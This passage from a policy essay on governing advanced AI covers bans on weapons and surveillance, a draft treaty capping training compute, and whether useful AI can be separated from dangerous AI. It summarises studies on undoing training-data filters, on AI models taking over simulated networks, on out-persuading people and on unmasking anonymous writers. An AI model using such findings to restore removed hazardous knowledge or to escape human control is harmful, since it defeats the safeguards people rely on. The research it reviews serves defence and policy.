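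This argument is weaker for surveillance. A country gains security if its rival gives up autonomous weapons, but it gains much less if the rival stops spying on its own citizens. The case for banning domestic surveillance therefore rests mainly on the rights of the people being watched. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, warn that AI is already enabling mass surveillance and eroding civil liberties.

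Governments have readily condemned surveillance in general terms. In 2021, China and the other 192 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six dangers came up at every workshop they held with diplomats and researchers. The six included autonomous weapons but not mass surveillance.

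The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as proof that smaller countries can create binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse to join. It is a weak precedent here, because those powers are the most likely to have early superintelligent systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better one, because the great powers joined it and inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But chemical weapons had arguably become less useful to strong armies by the time the convention was agreed, while military AI is becoming more useful.

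The campaign's timetable is also more modest than its appeal. The organisers suggest that by the end of 2026 there should be either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Even if governments had followed this plan, they would have ended the year without an enforceable ban. Governments discussed autonomous weapons separately at a conference in Geneva in November.

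### A ban on building superintelligence

A ban on particular uses of a superintelligent system works only if people decide what the system does. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on any development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, among the supporters. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000 signatures.

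One signatory, a professor at UNSW Sydney, explains the reasoning in an article that Stuff reprinted. Most efforts to govern AI have focused on its applications, but the leading companies' stated goal is superintelligence itself. If someone asked such a system to end climate change, it might decide to eliminate humans because they emit greenhouse gases. A list of forbidden uses would not prevent this, because the request was benevolent.

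Many people support both kinds of ban. Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed the statement and the Global Call.

### How the draft treaty would work

The statement is only a few lines long, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and share his fear of extinction, but they want a coalition of states to prevent it, rather than a single developer as in his pivotal act. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto.

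The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They instead limit the computation used for training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
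| Large | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The treaty would set a low limit for new models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times that limit. People could keep running existing models, including those above it.

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. The number also determines how long a secret training run would take. At low numerical precision, one H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so reaching the lower threshold takes

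10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching the upper one takes a hundred times as long, about two years.

Limits on computation would weaken over time if research continued. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 81 times as much computation today. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training across scattered, unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips.

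The same article exempts research on specific applications, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities towards superintelligence. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation. Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body could permit training runs above the upper limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

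Under the proposed exemption, whether an AI counts as safe depends on how general it is. A program that reads X-rays would qualify, but Amodei's virtual biologist probably would not, despite its medical purpose, because a system that can plan and direct a whole research programme in biology might do the same in AI.

Some exempt work is harder to classify. The drafters list "scientific discovery" as a specific application, but a model that discovers new mathematics might also discover a better training algorithm. Under the treaty, an international office would have to rule on such cases, and its decisions would determine how much of Amodei's promised scientific progress remained legal.

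### Aguirre's line between tools and replacements

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would allow more. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wants to keep people from building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than humans. He calls the systems that would still be allowed "Tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead.

The least worrying tools have only one of the three properties. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman but only at the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties, such as a highly capable general-purpose oracle that answers questions but never acts, are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would permit these with careful management.

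Aguirre also requires that tools be "strictly controllable", with people making the important decisions. If part of a system acts autonomously, its developer must estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. At present, researchers can prove such things only for fairly short and simple programs, though Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend the method.

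Aguirre's categories describe what makes a system dangerous more accurately than a count of operations does. A large but narrow weather model could exceed the treaty's limit and pose no threat. But his line is harder to enforce, because autonomy is easy to add. A company could turn Aguirre's permitted oracle into a forbidden system without training anything new, by running it in the loop of questions and actions that Bengio and his colleagues warned about. The draft treaty would prevent this for future models by stopping anyone from training the oracle, but people would also lose any benefits it might have had.

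### Forgone benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. They would prepare for a halt that could last decades. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without superintelligence and calls this "a real cost". He replies mainly that almost everyone will still get the benefits if people wait until superintelligence is safe, whereas a mistake made in haste could be permanent.

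This is too optimistic about waiting, because people who die during the halt would never benefit from superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, so some 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year halt. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If the halt removed the whole risk, a superintelligence would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the deaths in those 20 years, starting immediately, for the halt to result in more deaths than it prevented. For a 50-year halt, the threshold would be about a quarter.

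Even someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to accept a fairly short halt if the risk is that high, but the case for a very long halt is weaker. The case for a long halt is much stronger for someone who also cares about future generations, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Narrow medical systems would reduce the harm of any halt by saving some of the people who would otherwise die during it.

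### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others join, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the treaty they propose has to cover the whole world.

The treaty would encourage countries to join by giving members access to AI chips and refusing them to everyone else. If a country, member or not, still tried to build a superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes on its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

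This proposal also allows force, though with more safeguards than a pivotal act. An attacking state would have to explain its target publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The leading powers would review each attack afterwards. But they would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that never signed would also have no reason to accept these rules.

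The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Eight months later the same two countries began a much larger war against Iran, so the precedent also suggests that limited force may escalate.

Supporters can answer that a race would be more dangerous than enforcement, and that most countries would join once their leaders understood the risk. Much depends on whether American and Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence would probably destroy its owner. If they think it would make its owner supreme, each has a strong reason to cheat, and threatening smaller countries would not remove that reason.

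### Narrow systems that are weapons

A treaty that exempts narrow systems leaves many weapons legal, because the exemption covers a targeting program on the same grounds as a cancer-screening program. Software that recognises soldiers in drone footage, for example, has a specific application and could probably stay well below the limit on training. A government could also use existing models, which the treaty lets people keep running, to search its citizens' messages for signs of dissent.

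Aguirre's proposal has a similar gap. He wants any AI in weapons to be secure and trustworthy, which he thinks current AI is not, but AI that met this standard could still be used to kill people. He also worries that powerful tools could let someone make a chemical weapon without hiring a team of chemists. He would strictly limit which models developers may publish, but this would do little to constrain a government that builds its own.

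Scher and colleagues accept that AI could cause wars and severe oppression without being superintelligent. They prioritize preventing superintelligence because humanity could probably survive those other disasters. That priority is reasonable, but it means that separate bans on particular uses of AI are needed alongside their treaty. Those bans would be more likely to last if nobody had a superintelligent system to evade them with.

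### Whether a ban on building is easier to check

Scher and colleagues claim that it is "much easier" to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check what an existing one is doing. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 of these chips and can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues were comparing training with dangerous research by existing models, but the point applies at least as well to weapons and surveillance. A drone that a person controls may look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other.

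The advantage is smaller for the ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls a group of chips that small "effectively undetectable". He still expects a ban to cut the effort devoted to such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he considers this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10% the treaty's limits would take ten years, rather than one year, to weaken by a factor of three.

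Delay also makes a treaty harder to verify. In August 2025 the models then in use did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could let people keep running them. Models have improved considerably since, and a treaty that started now might have to monitor how people use them as well as what they train. The draft also allows inspections to be less intrusive at sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to plan air strikes or read its citizens' messages.

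## Can useful capability be separated from dangerous capability?

The draft treaty's exemption for drug discovery and Aguirre's plan for controllable tools both assume that developers can build AI that can do useful work but not much dangerous work. Whether they can do this depends on what they try to separate. Developers have had some success keeping hazardous knowledge out of models, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. They have had much less success building models that lack a general skill, such as breaking into computers or changing people's minds. Infrastructure, meaning chips and data centres, is the hardest of all for a government to reserve for civilian work.

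### Safe uses and their harmful counterparts

Many of the safe uses that people propose for early superintelligent systems have a harmful counterpart that needs nearly the same ability.

| Proposed safe use | Harmful counterpart | What both need | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | Design of toxic agents | Predicting what a molecule does to the body | Whether the search avoids toxicity or seeks it |
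| Finding software flaws to repair them | Finding software flaws to break in | Spotting a flaw and proving that it matters | Who learns of the flaw first |
| Epidemic monitoring | Population tracking | Data on where people go and whom they meet | Whether the data identifies people, and who sees it |
| Treaty monitoring | Espionage | Reading satellite images and intercepted signals | Whether the other country has agreed to it |
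| Health persuasion | Propaganda | Changing minds in conversation | What the message is, and who chose it |

Useful and dangerous capabilities sometimes differ very little. According to the 2026 paper *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could be misused to improve how a virus binds to human cells.

Treaty monitoring and spying may involve the same technical work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that countries routinely use reconnaissance satellites and electronic surveillance to check that others are keeping arms-control agreements. Spies use the same equipment without the other country's consent, and no developer can build that consent into a model.

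Epidemic monitoring is easier to separate from surveillance. A health agency can follow an outbreak by testing sewage, without identifying anyone. But tracing an infected person's contacts requires names, and police could use the same records to find out who attended a meeting.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues changed an AI model for designing drugs so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures that it predicted would be more poisonous.

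Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not how toxic its suggestions are. Anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules as a weapon would still have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients and avoid poisoning themselves. The experiment did not test whether AI helps with any of these steps.

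Removing the hazardous knowledge would have been a poor solution here, because drug designers use the same predictions to avoid poisons. Removal is more promising when few people need the knowledge for anything good.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to separate useful from dangerous capability by filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training text. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Before training, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strict version of their filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents for the final phase and restored the harmless ones. The classifier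 used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

On one test of hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while on unrelated subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

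The filter does not help if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An AI agent that can search the web might therefore look up what its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage probably does not need the model much. Their reply is good for a single fact, but weaker for a system that could read a thousand papers and combine them into a plan.

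The tests were also fairly mild. They used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, on models much weaker than commercial ones.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made it easier to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas abusive behaviour requires no precise knowledge. Filtering may therefore be less effective against surveillance and propaganda, which depend on few secret facts that a developer could leave out.

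In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data more finely, by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with a corresponding fraction of about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology.

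This result is encouraging because medicine and biology overlap a great deal. It also shows that a badly drawn line could remove useful capabilities, since the knowledge that Rathi and Radford removed so thoroughly is the kind most people want AI to have.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Filtering matters most for these models because their developers cannot monitor users or recall a released model. But if a user can easily restore the missing knowledge, the filter only delays misuse.

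Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful capability is lost when dangerous data is filtered out of training in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation affects a protein. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models of different sizes on data without any viral proteins.

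As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on filtered data achieved 99% of the usual improvement at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% of it for viral ones. Training these models on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that someone with suitable data could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. The two papers do not really conflict. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards could withstand, but computing time is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded this and argued that the data is harder to get. The retraining collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to create. That obstacle is much smaller for protein models, because most of the relevant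 sequences are public.

The cost of restoring the ability rises with model size. Making the protein model 20 times larger, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the cost from about $1 to between $47 and $79. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, undoing the filter on a model a thousand times larger than that might cost several hundred thousand dollars. That would stop most individuals but not a government, which could also train its own model without the filter.

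One response is to control the data as well as the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into tiers by risk, so that the most dangerous data could have the tightest controls. The protein experiments give this some support, because models trained without data on certain viral families mostly did not make up for the gap by learning from other families. But nobody can recall sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the idea suits future discoveries better than past ones.

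*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that developers can also use filtering to suppress any information they consider unwanted. For example, a government could remove knowledge of a massacre from a model with the same methods used to remove virology. By altering public data, it might also influence models that other developers train, without their knowledge.

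### General skills

Hazardous facts may come from a small share of the training text, but a skill such as programming draws on a very large part of it. Tests of three skills suggest that developers could not remove the dangerous part without making the model much less useful.

#### Attacking and defending networks

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. In one called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

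A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

These networks were small and undefended. The testers had already given the models a way in, nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute therefore cannot say whether the models could take over a well-defended network.

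Defenders need much the same skill as attackers. Someone who reports a software flaw has to show that an attacker could exploit it, or busy maintainers may ignore the report. Companies also pay people to break into their networks to find weaknesses. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, it limited who could use the model but did not remove the skill that attackers would need.

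Models' cyber skills also seem to improve along with their ordinary programming skills. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a research organisation, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similar pace is what one would expect if both depend on the same abilities, though it does not prove that they do.

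Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that Mythos is less alarming because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But if two companies reached a similar level within weeks, it is probably hard to build a model that programs very well without also giving it these cyber skills.

#### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the same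 AI coached the debaters, the gap narrowed but did not close.

In the last experiment, each participant could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This restriction reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. When participants answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

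The number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when claims were false. An honest campaign therefore has no built-in advantage over a dishonest one that uses the same AI. None of the experiments tested health advice, but a system that can persuade people to get vaccinated could presumably also persuade them not to.

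A rule that slowed AI down to human speed would take away much of a propagandist's advantage, but it would take the same advantage from a vaccination campaign. The rule would help only if propagandists would otherwise use the AI more, or more effectively, than health agencies would.

#### Identifying anonymous writers

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who each person was. It identified 226 correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. For nearly all the others it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

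The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing them. The researchers had to judge for themselves whether these matches were right.

The forum users were probably easier to identify than most people, because someone who links an account to their real name is not trying to hide. In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the posting histories of Reddit users in two and had language models match the halves among 10,000 candidates. They estimate that the method would find about 35% of the matches among a million candidates if one in ten identifications were allowed to be wrong. They stress that this is a rough extrapolation.

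Their methods rely mainly on what people write about, such as their work and interests, and less on their writing style. They involve summarising text, searching, and ranking the results. Removing those skills would make the model a poor research assistant, and a relief agency could no longer use it to find missing people after an earthquake.

The same kind of analysis can protect people. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined measurements of writing style with a language model in an agent built to identify who wrote news articles. They then used the agent's reasoning to guide a rewrite that kept the meaning but made the author harder to identify. A whistleblower trying to stay anonymous and an official trying to identify her both need to know which features of her writing give her away.

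### Reassigning a data centre

A vaccine factory cannot start making missiles next week, because its owners would first have to replace the machines, retrain the staff and find new suppliers. American car makers that switched to weapons in 1942 needed months of retooling before they could produce aircraft in large numbers.

An operator can repurpose a medical research data centre much faster than they could rebuild a factory, because the chips do the same kinds of arithmetic whatever the numbers describe. If the data centre runs a general model, the operator can switch from designing cancer drugs to planning an air campaign by changing only the instructions, the data and the connected tools. If it runs a narrow medical model, the operator has to load a different model, but this is still far quicker than rebuilding. A narrow system of the kind Suleyman recommends therefore limits what that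 model can do, but it doesn't stop the operator from using the same data centre for something else.

Fujimoto and Benz cite a similar contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require large physical facilities to produce and maintain, while AI is digital and people can advance it in small laboratories and computing clusters. The contrast is weaker for the leading models, which also need enormous data centres. But the same data centre could serve a hospital or an army, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is specialised.

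US Central Command has already used Claude, a commercial product on general sale, in the war with Iran. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, the US military could use a lead in civilian AI within about a month.

Some military uses take longer to set up. An army has to connect the model to secret networks and intelligence data, and its officers have to learn when to trust it. A missile design is of little use without a factory. The fastest uses to set up are those whose product is purely information, such as a way into an enemy's computers or a list of the government's critics. If a company spends $10 million a month on computing for drug research, one month's budget would pay for 2.5 million attempts to identify anonymous people at $4 a profile, the highest price that Lermen and colleagues paid.

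Whoever leads in civilian AI can therefore turn that lead to military use without building much that is new. The 10 million AI geniuses that Amodei imagines working on weapons could research cancer in peacetime, and the government could reassign them the day a war began.

A country that builds early superintelligent systems only to cure diseases could still start an arms race. Rivals will probably plan for what its data centres could do, however sincere their owners are about medicine, because the government might take them over in a crisis and reassign them with almost no warning. Few countries regard a neighbour's shipyard as a threat, because converting it to military use takes time, which gives them a chance to notice and respond.

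### Where separation works

Removing knowledge from a model works best when the knowledge is precise, comes from a small number of documents, and has few legitimate users. Some knowledge about pathogens probably meets these conditions, but knowledge about toxicity does not.

It also works better when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where outsiders cannot retrain it. A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. This is a weakness of filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could make use of it by opening a database of sensitive research to trusted users only.

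Another method confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run can then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a safer one for the public. Both arrangements protect against misuse by the public much better than against misuse by the developer, or by a government that can give the developer orders.

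It is unclear how much of this would apply to a superintelligent system. The filtering experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective as models grew, but none of those models could run experiments or spend a week reasoning about a problem. A system that outperforms the best chemists could presumably work out a good deal of the information about poisons that its developers had kept out of its training data.

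General skills mostly can't be separated into useful and dangerous ones, because a dangerous skill is usually a useful one applied to a different target. A developer can still build a narrow system, such as a program that only reads X-rays, but it would lack the broad ability that makes early superintelligent systems worth having.

Useful and dangerous infrastructure are even harder to separate, since almost nothing about a chip limits it to medical use. Anyone who wants the benefits of a general system without its military and surveillance uses will therefore have to restrict the people who give it instructions, including governments.

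## Can a supplier hold a government to limits on use?

A company that sells AI to a government can write limits on its use into the contract. These limits work only if the company continues to want them, the government accepts and obeys them, and the company can bear the consequences of insisting on them. The companies' own record of keeping such limits matters first, because a limit no longer restricts the government once the supplier drops it.

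### Companies that changed their own rules

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recalls that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The new version dropped those words and told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others, giving the development or use of weapons as an example. Under the new terms, an army could buy ChatGPT for planning or paperwork.

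In 2018 Google promised not to work on weapons, or on anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them (quoted in Fortune, 2024). It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 Google removed both promises and instead committed to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

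The old pledge was already fairly loose. Google had never ruled out military work, and it could have argued that the principal purpose of a targeting map is to organise information. But employees could at least check a particular contract against the old wording, whereas the new wording does not forbid any technology by name.

Both companies had made these promises to the public, so they could rewrite them without anyone's consent. A contract only partly solves this problem. A supplier can usually waive a clause that restricts its customer, and the people a surveillance limit protects generally cannot sue to enforce the contract because they are not parties to it.

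### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

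They also agreed to advise their customer by briefing officials on what future models might do, taking part in simulated crises and forecasting the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in that last task. The arrangement lets a supplier warn that a model is not ready for some use before anyone relies on it, but officials can ignore this advice, unlike a contractual limit.

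Anthropic set limits on how the U.S. government could use Claude. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two lawsuits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026, the usage policy for defence work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

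The Pentagon accepted these two limits for about two years. During that time, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

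Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that if used for domestic surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national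 security and essential to it.

### Two exceptions or many

On CNBC in November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

The contracts make it hard to believe that Anthropic was refusing all battlefield work in the February dispute. All four of the July 2025 agreements, including Anthropic's, provide for refining models in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and a company with that policy could hardly have signed one. Lin also lists as undisputed that only two restrictions remained in the end, though the government had good reason to contest this.

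Michael's list matches Anthropic's general usage policy better, and a weapons maker buying the ordinary commercial product would presumably have had to accept that policy. His account also fits the start of the negotiations, when Anthropic had more restrictions to give up, better than the end. By February the company was refusing two uses. The redactions could still hide a disagreement about how to define those uses.

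Michael's more serious complaint, made in a court declaration, is that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a phone call would be useless to a commander with 90 seconds to stop a missile. Requiring one would also give Anthropic a role in operations that Amodei said he did not want. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

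### The orders of 27 February

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

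Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the California case, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Two days after the memo, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

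Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Lin suspends the designation and both orders of 27 February | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2 to 1 |
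| Must the supplier be malicious? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because negotiations had failed |
| Effect | Cancels this designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems |

### Judge Lin's judgment

Much of the California case concerned what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The Pentagon also tests each new model before installing it.

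The government therefore stopped defending the claim about sabotage in mid-operation and argued that it could not trust Anthropic's future models. Its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). This worry is reasonable, and Davidson and his co-authors raise a similar one about models with secret loyalties. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so the worry cannot explain why it singled out Anthropic.

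Lin concluded that the difference was Anthropic's public criticism. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is not sabotaging or subverting a system. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

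The judgment does not let suppliers impose limits on use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her March injunction did not require it to use Claude. Under her reasoning, the government cannot punish a company for arguing publicly for a limit, but it can buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was sympathetic to the government from the start. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk quotes them, against judicial management of military technology in wartime.

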